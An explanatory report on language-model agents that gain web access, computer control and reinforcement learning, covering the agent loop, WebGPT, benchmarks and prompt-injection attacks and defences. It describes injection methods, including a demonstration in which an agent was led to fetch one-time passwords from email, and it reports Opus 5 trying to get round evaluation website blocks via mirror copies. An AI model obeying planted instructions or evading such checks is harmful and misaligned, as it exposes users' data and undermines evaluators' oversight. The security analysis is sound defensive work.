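# Language models with internet access, control of files and reinforcement-learned goals: what they gain and what could go wrong

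## What is added to a language model, and when

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It writes an answer piece by piece, adding each piece to the text before predicting the next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. In the last few years, developers have added three things to these models: a connection to the internet, control of the files and programs on a computer, and reinforcement learning on tasks, in which the model makes many attempts and the behaviour that scored well becomes more likely. A model with all three can carry out a fair amount of office work from a single instruction. It can also act where nobody meant it to, as several did in 2026, and people in the field disagree about how much access and control to give models and at what stage.

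### The model on its own

When OpenAI opened ChatGPT to outside services in 2023, it said they were needed because "the only thing language models can do out-of-the-box is emit text" (quoted in CMSWire). The text may contain good instructions, but some other process has to carry them out. *Language Agents* (Yao, 2024) attributes this limit to the models' training, which teaches them "to write, not to act".

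Such a model is also limited in what it can write about. Everything it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Komeili, Shuster and Weston (2021) pointed out in *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* that this knowledge stops at the point when the training data was collected. The weights also store it in a compressed form that loses detail, which is one way to understand why models hallucinate, or produce plausible but false statements.

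Suppose the owner of a small firm types, "find three suppliers, put their prices in my spreadsheet and email the cheapest". A model with none of the additions will still answer. It can name three companies from its training data, give prices that are out of date or invented, lay them out in a table and draft a polite email. The owner then has to check the prices, copy the table and send the message. A bad draft has done no harm yet, because nothing outside the conversation has changed.

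### The agent loop

Software around the model closes the gap between writing and acting. It looks in the model's output for text in an agreed format and treats that text as an order. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes nearly the same procedure for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Applied to the owner's request, it goes like this:

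1. The software sends the model the request, together with a list of tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, what it does and what details it needs.
2. The model writes either an ordinary answer or a tool call, which is a structured piece of text that names a tool and fills in the details: a web search, say, for wholesale prices of cardboard boxes.
3. The software runs the search.
4. It adds the results, as text, to everything that came before, and sends the whole to the model again.
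5. The model continues from this longer text, with another tool call or with an answer. When a message arrives that contains no tool call, the loop ends and control returns to the owner.

The model only produces text in this procedure, but the result is that a search is run, or an email is sent if that is what the tool in step 2 does. Bolin notes that one request from a user may lead to hundreds of tool calls. Each result adds to the text that the model must take in, and every model has a limit on how much it can take in, so the software sometimes has to replace the earlier history with a shorter version. The tools don't always run on the user's own computer. Anthropic runs some of them, including web search, on its own servers, where the model may search and read several times before the customer's program receives anything. The process pauses when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

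An agent is a language model run in such a loop, choosing actions and seeing their results until it stops or somebody stops it. The word comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a function that takes an observation and returns an action, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* explains. It may suggest too much, as the World Economic Forum's *ChatGPT’s web search and the path to AI agents* conceded in 2023, because it raises the question of whether these systems have goals as people do. Defining an agent by the loop is enough for most of what follows. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* makes a more useful distinction, between agents and workflows. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the order of the steps beforehand and the model carries them out, whereas an agent picks each next step itself, so nobody can list in advance what it will do.

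In this report, the harness is the software around the model that runs its tool calls, returns the results and enforces limits. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) defines a harness by four conditions and argues for each by describing a system without it. Without the loop, the system answers once and stops. Without tools, it can't perceive or change anything beyond its own text. Without management of what enters that text, old results pile up and the model's work gets worse. Without control mechanisms that hold whether or not the model obeys, the system acts, but nobody can contain it or tell whether it did what it reports. The fourth condition is the one safety depends on, but it looks more like a standard for a good harness than part of the definition, since a loop with tools and no checks can still send an email.

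### Words for what an agent does and may do

A side effect is a change outside the conversation that the agent's action causes. For many agents, it is the main product. Bolin remarks that what matters in a programming agent's work is often the code it has changed on the user's machine, and that the closing message is little more than a sign that it has finished. The agent's message may not match what it changed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that reports a booking. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database, regardless of what the agent wrote. Similarly, if an agent tells the owner of the firm that it has emailed the supplier, the owner can check the sent-mail folder to confirm it.

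The scope of a task is the set of systems and actions that the user or developer has authorised for it. In the example, the spreadsheet is within scope and the payroll file in the same folder is not, though the same permission may open both. The instruction to "email the cheapest" is less clear. It might mean asking the cheapest supplier for a quotation, placing an order with it, or sending the lowest price to the owner. A person would ask which was meant. OpenAI trained its ChatGPT agent to ask before it sent an email or completed a purchase. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked in 91% of the test cases where it should have, though the company thinks faults in the test made this figure too low.

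A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. In Codex, the harness initially gives the model instructions that specify which folders it may write to, whether it has network access and when it must ask the user's permission to run a command. The sandbox covers only the tool Codex uses to run commands. Tools that a user adds from other providers are not covered, and those providers must set their own limits.

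A reward is a number that scores an attempt during training, which adjusts the agent to earn higher rewards. In WebShop, a simulated online shop that Yao uses for training and testing, the agent receives a written shopping instruction, searches, picks an item and buys it, and the program returns a reward between 0 and 1. The reward measures only what the designers chose to measure. An AI system is aligned when its goals and behaviour match what the people responsible for it intend. An agent that had learned to fill every cell of a spreadsheet, whether or not the prices were true, would be misaligned in a small way. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, and an unaligned superintelligence is one whose goals conflict with human interests.

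### Three additions that come apart

Public discussion tends to treat internet access, control of files and goal-directed training as one package. They are separable, and developers have separated them.

Internet access on its own is the oldest case. BlenderBot, a conversational model with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), could not use the internet. *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022) describes its successor, BlenderBot 2.0, which had the same size and much the same training, but was also trained to issue search queries and use the results. A separate, smaller network wrote the queries. BlenderBot 2.0 had no control over anybody's files. When Komeili and colleagues tested their search-using models, they sent queries to a real search engine but took the text of the pages from a stored copy of the web. The internet access that matters for safety is live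 access, which means exchanging data with real outside servers. A model can benefit from many web pages with very little live access.

The settings that Bolin describes control file access and network access separately, so a user can let an agent rewrite a folder while blocking its commands from the network. An agent "without internet access" is one whose tool calls cannot reach other servers. The user's machine usually still needs an internet connection, because the harness running on it must contact the model in the developer's data centre.

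Reinforcement learning requires neither web access nor control of files. Yao describes an experiment with text adventure games in which a language model, trained on records of human play, proposed moves and a second network, trained by reinforcement learning, learned which of them earned points. Over 28 games, the pair averaged 9.4% of the available score, against 1.8% without reinforcement learning. Both scores are low, and the reinforcement learning trained the second network, whereas today's developers apply it to the language model itself. But the comparison isolates what reinforcement learning contributed. Even training for web tasks does not require live web access. World of Bits, an earlier set of web tasks that Yao reproduces in part, used recordings of real sites' responses to human users, partly to avoid flooding the sites with requests. If the agent made a request that no person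 had made, the attempt ended with a reward of zero. This protected the websites, but it also meant that the agent got no reward for a good route missing from the recordings.

Internet access and file control belong to the harness, which, as de Macedo says, surrounds the model and does not modify it. Someone can therefore remove them by changing a setting. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, so any tendencies it has produced remain after internet access and file control are removed.

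In practice, the additions also depend on one another. Anthropic publishes standard formats for a few common tools, such as running commands and editing files, and reports that Claude uses these more reliably, and recovers better from errors, than with equivalent tools that customers design themselves. It attributes this to training that included thousands of successful runs with exactly those formats. A developer can remove the tools from a trained model or give tools to a model without such training, but the model without the training will work less well than its list of permissions suggests.

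### The supplier request, one addition at a time

With internet access alone, the agent finds three real suppliers and their current prices. It reports them in the conversation, and the owner copies them into the spreadsheet. The agent can send the email if its connection lets it submit forms or use a mail service. If it can only fetch pages, the email remains a draft. The division between internet access and control of files is less clear when the spreadsheet is online, because an agent that can sign in to the right website can change the file without controlling the owner's computer.

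With control of files alone, the agent can open the spreadsheet, add the columns and correct a broken formula. It may find last year's quotations in a neighbouring folder and use those. It cannot look up today's prices, and any email it writes will stay in the outbox until something else connects to the internet. Control of files is much more useful for programming than for this task. Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, calls that year's programming agents a step change because they can run the code they write and correct its errors. The agent can now also do damage, such as overwriting the only copy of the owner's figures.

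Reinforcement learning alone doesn't give the model access to anything new, and its answer to the owner is still text. The sums may now be right and the table complete, if training rewarded those things, but the prices are no more recent than before.

With internet access and control of files but without the training, a model can in principle do every step of the job. It is doubtful whether it will get through them all, because an early mistake, such as reading a price per hundred as a price per box, carries into each later step. With the training as well, the agent can search, compare, enter the prices, reopen the file to check them and send the message while the owner does something else. Most of the benefit comes from the owner not having to be there, but this also means that if the agent misinterpreted "email the cheapest", the supplier may find out before the owner does.

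### How the additions arrived

The products came in roughly the order of reading, then calling services, then operating a computer.

- In July 2021 Komeili and colleagues, at Facebook AI Research, presented dialogue models that wrote their own search queries and drew on the results.
- In December 2021 came *WebGPT* (2021), a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had taught to search, follow links and scroll in a text-based browser.
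- On 23 March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins, which, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), gave ChatGPT current information, computation and third-party services, though the browsing plugin could not submit forms or carry out transactions, as *New ChatGPT Plugins Link Present-Day Internet and Third-Party Apps to Generative AI* (2023) reported.
- Also in 2023 Auto-GPT popularised an early form of the arrangement in which one agent manages the work of others.
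- In October 2024 Anthropic released computer use, with which Claude could work a desktop from screenshots by moving the mouse and typing.
- In 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which carried out tasks in a remote browser.
- On 17 July 2025 it published the system card for ChatGPT agent, which joined Operator's browser to a research tool, a command line with restricted network access and connections to users' accounts such as Google Drive.
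- The agents of 2026 can keep the loop going for hours on one instruction.

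## Internet access: reading, sending and acting online

People use "internet access" loosely for very different arrangements, from an agent that looks things up in saved copies of web pages to one signed in to its user's bank. These arrangements are easier to compare as a scale, on which each step lets the agent do something new and also lets more information out.

| Step | What the agent can newly do | What leaves the user's side |
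|---|---|---|
| Stored pages | Read text that somebody saved earlier | Nothing |
| Search service | Find current pages on any subject | The words of each query |
| Following links | Open the pages that other pages point to | The address of each page |
| Filling in forms | Send a site text of its own composing, such as an order or an edit | Whatever the agent types |
| Logged-in accounts | Read private messages, send mail and pay in the user's name | Whatever the accounts hold |
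| Unrestricted network use | Run any program that exchanges data with any server | Whatever the agent can read |

The early dialogue models of Komeili and colleagues reached the first two steps, since they sent real queries but read stored pages. ChatGPT's first browsing plugin reached the third. Anthropic says a browser agent can open addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files. That puts such an agent on the fourth step, and on the fifth if the browser is signed in to any site. The order is not strict. A programming agent with an open network connection may have the last step without the one before it, because a command line needs no account.

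### Reading that changes things

The first three steps are not always just reading, because following a link can change a site's records. A browser fetches a page with a type of request called GET, which under the standard for web traffic should only retrieve information. Sites are supposed to use other types of request for anything that changes their records, but nothing enforces this. If a programmer has put "delete this entry" behind an ordinary link, any program that follows the link deletes the entry. OpenAI acknowledged in its summary of WebGPT, its 2021 browsing model, that following existing links "can have side-effects". Such links are rare for anonymous visitors but more common for an agent signed in to an account, and the site treats the agent's clicks as the user's own.

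An agent can also send information out while reading the web. Suppose the owner of the small firm wants boxes for a client's unannounced product, and the spreadsheet names it. If the agent puts that name into a search query, it tells the search company about the product, even with no attacker involved. Web addresses can carry data too. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that any tool that can request a web address, load an image or even just show the user a link can pass information to an outsider. The risk within the third step therefore depends a good deal on who writes the address. An agent that can only click on links it finds reveals little more than which links it chooses, but one that writes its own addresses can put text into them, which leaks data nearly as well as submitting a form.

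### WebGPT

WebGPT was at the third step and could click only on links it found. Its designers worked out early how to train a model to browse and what might go wrong.

At each turn, the model received a written summary containing the question, the text of the current page around the cursor, its past actions and the number of actions left. This summary was its only memory of earlier turns. The model had to reply with a command, which could send a query to Microsoft's Bing search engine, follow a numbered link, find a phrase in the page, scroll, return to the top or go back. Another command, quote, saved a passage as a reference, with the page's title and domain. Any other text used up an action and had no effect. When the model ended its browsing or reached a limit (100 actions in the evaluations), it received the question and its saved quotations and wrote an answer from them.

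Most of the questions came from ELI5, a collection taken from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-3, the model underneath, did not know the format of the commands, so training began with imitation. Contractors answered questions in the same browser, about 6,000 times in all, and the model learned to predict what they did. Imitation alone is unlikely to take a model far beyond the people it imitates. The team therefore also showed contractors pairs of answers written by models, about 21,500 pairs, and asked which was better. From most of these choices it trained a second network, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The estimated probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is then

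P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

so equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of one point means about 73%.

The team tried two ways of using the scores. In reinforcement learning, the model browses, answers and receives the score as its reward, minus a penalty for straying too far from the imitation model. Best-of-n sampling involves no further training: the imitation model answers the same question n times, and the software keeps the answer with the highest score. *WebGPT* reports that people preferred the reinforcement-learned model to the imitation model in 58% of comparisons, and the best of 64 answers in 68%. Combining the methods was hardly better than sampling alone. Sampling probably beat reinforcement learning partly because the model visits many more websites in 64 attempts, and the software can compare the answers afterwards. Another likely reason is that reinforcement learning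 is more likely to find answers that the reward model overrates. The main results therefore came from a version without reinforcement learning, which had to write 64 answers to every question.

People preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The 56% figure is more informative because the demonstrators used the same browser and gave references as WebGPT did, whereas many ELI5 questions attract only a few careless replies. But it doesn't measure how often the answers were true, because the contractors judged whether the references supported the claims and did no research of their own. Two contractors also agreed on which answer was better only 73% of the time. Training on such judgements rewards a model for picking references that people will find convincing, and the team saw early signs of this.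 On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, which was better than GPT-3 and worse than people. When asked about making wishes, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

WebGPT had live web access during training as well as afterwards, and its paper warns about the risks of access during training. If the model had been able to use forms, the paper argues, it could have edited Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. No demonstrator would have done this, but if the model had stumbled on the trick, reinforcement learning would probably have strengthened it. (Best-of-n sampling might also have selected the resulting answer, but would not have made the next such edit more likely.) The team rated the actual risk as very low, because the model could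 only search and follow links and was far too weak to find a way around that restriction. For later systems, the paper concludes that "as the capabilities of models increase, so should the burden of proof of safety", for web access in training as well as in use. It also suggests tripwire tests to catch exploitative behaviour early. Some people in the field thought OpenAI should not have built WebGPT at all.

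### With and without the web

WebGPT also provided a fairly clean measurement of how much web access helps. GPT-3 answered TriviaQA, a set of short quiz questions, once on its own and once with access to WebGPT's output. Accuracy rose from 58.7% to 69.5% with that output. Where neither the question nor the answer overlapped with the training set, it rose from 39.0% to 52.4%.

Current models know far more and search far better than GPT-3 did, so the old difference is a poor guide to how much they gain from internet access. Newer tests often don't isolate that gain. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, the size of the gain depends heavily on the questions. On ArXivMath, a set of self-contained research-level problems, the model scored 90.8% without tools and 91.3% with them. BrowseComp asks for facts that are hard to find on the open web. A team of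 ten Opus 5 agents scored 93.6% on it, 3.1 points more than the best single agent. All the BrowseComp runs had search, so the score measures skill at searching and does not show how many answers the model already knew.

Anthropic ran Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that are hard even for specialists, without tools and again with search, page fetching and code execution. This comes closer to measuring what internet access adds, but any difference between the runs also includes the effect of code execution, and the exam's designers chose questions that a quick search would not answer. According to *BrowseMaster* (2025), GAIA, another common benchmark, combines reasoning, browsing and general tool use. Comparisons between papers are even less reliable. *BrowseMaster* tested its agents on a random sample of 200 BrowseComp questions to limit the number of searches, and took some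 rivals' scores from the rivals' own papers.

A model tested on the open web may find the test's answers online. To prevent this, the WebGPT team hid any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question. Anthropic blocks sites known to discuss the exam, has another model review the transcripts, and marks an answer wrong if the agent took it from such a source. These measures are imperfect. In several evaluations, Opus 5 tried to get round the software that blocked certain websites, for instance by looking for mirror copies. Grading is also a weak point because the grader is usually a model. On DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks, changing the grader can move scores by 10 to 25 points, though the systems' ranking stays the same.

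Developers can avoid the live web by testing agents on recordings of sites, as in World of Bits, or on imitations. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) describes the shift from these methods to live testing, including a benchmark of 300 tasks on 15 popular websites. Mind2Web, an offline dataset, scores an agent by how closely it follows a recorded sequence of human actions, so an agent loses marks for taking a good route that nobody recorded. Live tests give credit for such routes, but sites change, so scores taken months apart may not be comparable.

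### Why a model may obey a web page

An agent that browses the open web reads text written by strangers, some of whom try to manipulate it. Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads that the agent then obeys as if it were an instruction. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected pages that a browser agent in public use had read between September 2025 and September 2026 and that software had flagged as suspicious. Three language models judged that about 58,000 of some 1.09 million such pages, or 5%, contained an instruction meant to redirect an agent. The share for the web as a whole can't be inferred from these preselected pages, but they show that the attacks exist outside laboratories.

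Prompt injections work because of how a model receives its input. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this as F(p‖d), meaning that the software joins the task p and the data d into one text and the model F continues from the whole. If d contains an instruction, the model can rely only on its training to recognize that the instruction lacks authority. Willison named the attack after SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for, say, a surname. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of the command before inserting the surname. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this fix fails for language models because ordinary language, unlike SQL, has no grammar that separates commands from data, and because models learn to follow instructions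 wherever they appear. Developers can mark off the untrusted part with special characters or labels, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that these give no hard boundary because they depend on the model respecting them.

It is also unclear what separating instructions from data should mean. A rule against ever acting on a page's contents would block the attack, but it would also stop the agent from doing much of its job. For example, the supplier's page may have an instruction for trade customers to request a quotation by email, and a useful agent will follow it even though it comes from a stranger. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) observes that a more nuanced policy would have to find the instructions in the data and then decide whether the agent should follow them.

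*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that models which represent instructions and data in the same internal space cannot prevent every attack unless something else enforces a separation. It compares these models to ordinary computers, which keep programs and data in the same memory. Ordinary computers became usable through enforcement from outside that memory, and the proof does not settle how rare successful attacks can become.

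### The dangerous combination

The harm an injection can do depends on what else the agent has access to. Willison warns about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a means of sending information out. The attacker's text can direct such an agent to find the data and send it. The theft fails if any of the three is missing. An email account alone supplies all three, because it holds private messages, receives text from anyone and can send mail.

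*Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes how the security team of Brave, a browser company, demonstrated this risk for an agent with logged-in accounts. The team hid text on a web page and asked Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to summarise the page. Comet then fetched one-time passwords from the user's email and opened banking pages. Browsers normally stop one site from reading another's data, but an agent acting as the user can move between sites as freely as the user can.

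Willison's rule mainly covers data theft. An agent with no access to private data can still delete files or place an order if it follows instructions on a web page, so the tests Anthropic uses include data destruction and unintended payments.

### How often attacks succeed

Published attack success rates range from zero to nearly 100%, depending mostly on how hard the attacker tries. Chen and colleagues gave seven models 1,024 tasks on pages with real injections. They first tested each injection as they had found it. If it failed, other models rewrote it based on what the agent had done, for up to 64 attempts in total. Some attacks aimed only to change the answer the user received, while others aimed to change something in an account or file.

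| Model | As found | After rewriting | Rewritten, aimed at the answer | Rewritten, aimed at an account or file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
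| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

Most of the attacks in the first column were not written for these agents, and a determined attacker can revise an attack that fails, so those results don't show that the problem is nearly solved. However, most real attackers don't get 64 attempts with a view of the agent's behaviour.

Anthropic's own browser tests give lower figures. Without added safeguards, 0.9% of attacks on Sonnet 5 and 3.7% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded. But an attacker needs only one success, and with ten attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded at least once in 9 of the 129 scenarios (7%) for Sonnet 5. That is close to the 7.9% in the last column of the table, although the attacks were different. For Opus 4.8, the model before Opus 5, they succeeded in 81 of the 129.

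With Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported this result, but noted that OpenAI had conceded the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. The result is good, but the sample is small. Even if the scenarios were a random draw from everything attackers try, the result would be consistent with attacks succeeding in about 2% of scenarios. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Comparable figures from other developers were scarce this spring. VentureBeat found that OpenAI had published a single score, for known attacks on one kind of connection, and that Google had published none.

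A benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with government institutes and several developers allows some comparison between models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. With one attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%. But Anthropic notes that one text planted on a public page can reach every agent that reads it. At a rate of 0.2%, a page read by 10,000 agents would redirect about 20 of them.

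Resistance to attacks in one setting also does not carry over to another. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tried 140 hand-written attacks on browser agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and none succeeded. Earlier papers reported success rates of 42 to 98%, which he attributes largely to older models and to attack text optimised by reinforcement learning. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did much worse as programming agents, where instructions planted in add-on skills succeeded up to 100% of the time. Saban thinks this is because developers had hardened the models for the browser, where most of the attacks had been.

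### Defences

The difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 without safeguards suggests that much of the improvement has come from training the model to resist planted instructions. Developers then add software around the model. Anthropic's strongest setting checks incoming content for planted instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. For Opus 4.8, this reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 31.5% to 0.08%. The previous generation's weaker safeguards also helped. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic reported that they reduced the rate for Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%.

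Detectors can mistake harmless pages for attacks, because many such pages contain instructions such as "click here to continue". In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra was the best general-purpose detector but still raised a false alarm on about one harmless page in seven. Claude Opus 5.5 did so on fewer than one in twenty but missed more attacks. A small detector that the team trained for the task was more accurate than either and cost about 18 cents per thousand pages, though it had the advantage of training on pages from the same collection as the test pages. Models can also obey attacks that they are able to recognise. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model identified the page as an attack when detection was its only task. It therefore makes sense to run detection as a separate step rather than rely on the agent to notice attacks while it works.

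Willison distrusts all detectors. He argues that a product that catches 95% of attacks fails by the standards of web security, because attackers can keep trying until they find the other 5%. *Building Browser Agents* similarly argues that even a small failure rate is too high for agents with access to email or banking. Both arguments favour limits that hold even when the model is fooled. Vendors have usually fixed reported leaks with such limits, closing the route through which data left rather than teaching the model to recognise the attack.

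In a more thorough version, a model with no power to act reads the untrusted pages. It passes only values of a fixed type to a second model, which can act but never sees the pages. In the supplier example, the first model could return three prices as numbers, which can't contain an instruction to forward the firm's mail. A page could still give a false price. The design also suits only tasks whose results fit into such values. If the owner wants the agent to read the suppliers' terms and negotiate by email, a model that can send email has to read free text written by strangers.

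## Control of files and a computer

Even without a prompt injection from an attacker, an agent that controls a computer can do serious damage by deleting or overwriting something its user needed. How much damage it can do depends on its level of control.

1. Reading chosen files. The agent can look up last year's quotations but can't change them.
2. Writing in one folder. It can fill in the owner's spreadsheet, and it can also overwrite it.
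3. Running commands. The agent types instructions to the operating system. This brings many other abilities with it, because a command can install software or run a program that the agent has just written.
4. Operating the screen. With the mouse and keyboard, the agent can use programs that were built only for people, such as an old accounting package.
5. Holding passwords and keys. A key, or token, is a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password. It lets the agent do whatever the key allows on every system that accepts it.
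6. Administering the machine. The agent can change any file or setting, including the logs that record its actions and the settings that limit it.

The grades overlap because programmers often leave keys in ordinary files, where an agent allowed to run commands can find keys nobody meant it to have. The potential harm also depends on what the machine contains. An agent with full administrative rights over an empty temporary machine can do less harm than one with a single key to a firm's live database.

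Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows how a product can treat the grades differently. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, can read and search files without any check. In auto mode, it can also edit files inside the project folder, since version-control software keeps earlier versions. A separate model examines commands, web requests and changes outside the folder before they take effect.

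Each grade also makes the agent more useful. A model starts a new conversation with only its weights and the text it receives, but an agent that keeps notes in a folder can read them again next week. A model that adds a column of numbers in words may predict a wrong digit, but it can write a program that adds them exactly. It can also run a program to check its work and correct what fails. Keys let the agent work on the mail server, the online shop and the firm's cloud storage as well.

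### What a computer adds to a model

*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a computer helps language models with problems other than programming. Seven models from 2025 were tested both answering directly and working in a sandbox, a Linux system with Python and some scientific libraries. In the sandbox, the models had three tools, which let them run commands, view or edit files, and declare the task finished. The instructions encouraged them to explore and to calculate with programs, and they had up to 100 rounds to write an answer into a file. Except on the long-document questions, the total text a model read and wrote in the sandbox had the same limit as a single direct answer, so a larger text allowance can't explain the gains from using the sandbox.

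The questions came from existing tests of competition mathematics, undergraduate physics, chemistry, expert-level medicine, reading sets of long documents, and following instructions with constraints that a program can check. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first without the sandbox and then with it.

| Model | Maths | Instructions | Physics | Chemistry | Long documents | Medicine |
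|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.6 → 92.2 | 59.3 → 72.0 | 46.7 → 52.5 | 83.3 → 84.4 | 60.5 → 61.8 | 37.0 → 38.0 |
| GPT-5 | 87.8 → 97.9 | 71.3 → 78.3 | 41.0 → 45.8 | 81.1 → 81.6 | 66.3 → 66.8 | 55.8 → 49.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 89.8 → 97.7 | 60.3 → 74.7 | 37.6 → 45.2 | 76.7 → 77.8 | 60.8 → 63.8 | 38.8 → 41.6 |
| MiniMax M2 | 71.3 → 76.3 | 73.0 → 61.3 | 30.3 → 35.8 | 54.0 → 68.4 | 52.3 → 58.5 | 26.2 → 28.2 |
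| Kimi K2 | 90.2 → 94.4 | 65.0 → 68.7 | 40.6 → 42.3 | 74.4 → 77.6 | 60.3 → 61.8 | 40.4 → 35.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 26.0 → 41.5 | 34.7 → 40.3 | 23.9 → 28.9 | 48.7 → 54.0 | 24.6 → 23.9 | 14.4 → 18.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 46.0 → 32.5 | 33.7 → 29.0 | 22.9 → 25.6 | 56.4 → 49.3 | 8.6 → 10.5 | 10.2 → 9.4 |

The paper describes the stronger models' gains as consistent, which is nearly right, since the six larger models improved in 32 of 36 comparisons. Two of the four losses were in medicine, where the average change was about zero, probably because those questions require little calculation. Scores rose most in mathematics, by about 8 points on average, and there the models ran calculations in 43% of their rounds. The gains in following instructions also make sense. One task asked for three sentences about medieval history with equal numbers of characters and no word in common. A model would struggle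 to do this without running code, but in the sandbox it wrote a program that searched through candidate sentences and found 363 combinations that worked.

The smallest model did worse in four of the six subjects. It took nearly twice as many rounds as the others and rarely did anything useful in them.

The results don't isolate the effect of access to files and commands, because the sandbox was connected to the internet. In one chemistry task, a model downloaded a program that turns the names of compounds into molecular structures. A model could in principle also have looked up the answers, so the team reworded the problems to prevent this and checked a sample of the runs by hand.

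In a further test, models using the sandbox averaged 35.6% when the long documents were in the prompt and 49.6% when they were stored as files. Most of that gain comes from two models that did very badly with the documents in the prompt. One of them, Claude, scored 11.9% that way and 61.8% with files, but it had scored 60.5% with no sandbox. The clearer benefit of files is that a model can process less text, because it can search for the relevant passage and read only that. Qwen3-Coder processed about 13,000 tokens (the pieces in which models read and write text) per question with files, instead of 103,000. On shorter questions, the sandbox usually increased the amount of text. DeepSeek, for example, went from about 3,600 tokens to 22,000 on a chemistry question.

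Cheng and colleagues then trained the two Qwen models in the sandbox by reinforcement learning. They used general reading exercises, stored the reading material as files, often among unrelated ones, and based the reward on the final answer. The small model's score in the sandbox rose from 32.5% to 53.3% in mathematics and from 49.3% to 63.3% in chemistry, and its average number of rounds fell from 23.7 to 7.0. When it was trained on the same exercises without a sandbox, its mathematics score in the sandbox reached only 33.1%, so it had mainly lacked practice with the computer. Training in the sandbox also raised its mathematics score without the sandbox, from 46.0% to 51.0%. Qwen3-Coder, which already used the computer well, gained 12 points on long documents but changed little elsewhere and fell slightly in medicine and instruction following.

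### Long tasks at the screen

Unlike those questions, which all had short answers, office work involves many connected steps, and agents still often fail to complete it. The best agents have little room left to improve on the original OSWorld, a test of desktop tasks that take a person about two minutes. *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that several models have reported scores above the human level on a checked version of the test. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaced these tasks with 108 longer ones, which take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim using a policy document, receipts, bank records and an earlier report, while new emails arrive that change what it should claim.

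Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and there are two ways to add them up. Let s be the agent's score on a task, from 0 to 1, and N the number of tasks. *RSIAgent* (2026) gives the formulas:

partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / N

The partial score includes work on unfinished tasks, so an agent that did 80% of every task and finished none would have a partial score of 80% and a full completion rate of zero. When the test came out in June 2026, the best agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%, at about $72 per task. In August, *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported a full completion rate of 21.2% and a partial score of 53.3% for its largest model.

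OpenAI later reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are partial scores, so 72.6% should be compared with 54.8%; comparing it with 20.6% would greatly exaggerate the progress. Even the comparison with 54.8% is rough, because the test has changed since June and not everyone runs all of it. *RSIAgent*, for instance, used the August release and only 82 of the tasks. Agents have probably improved a good deal, but GPT-6 Astra could have scored 72.6% while fully completing anywhere from none of the tasks to 72.6% of them.

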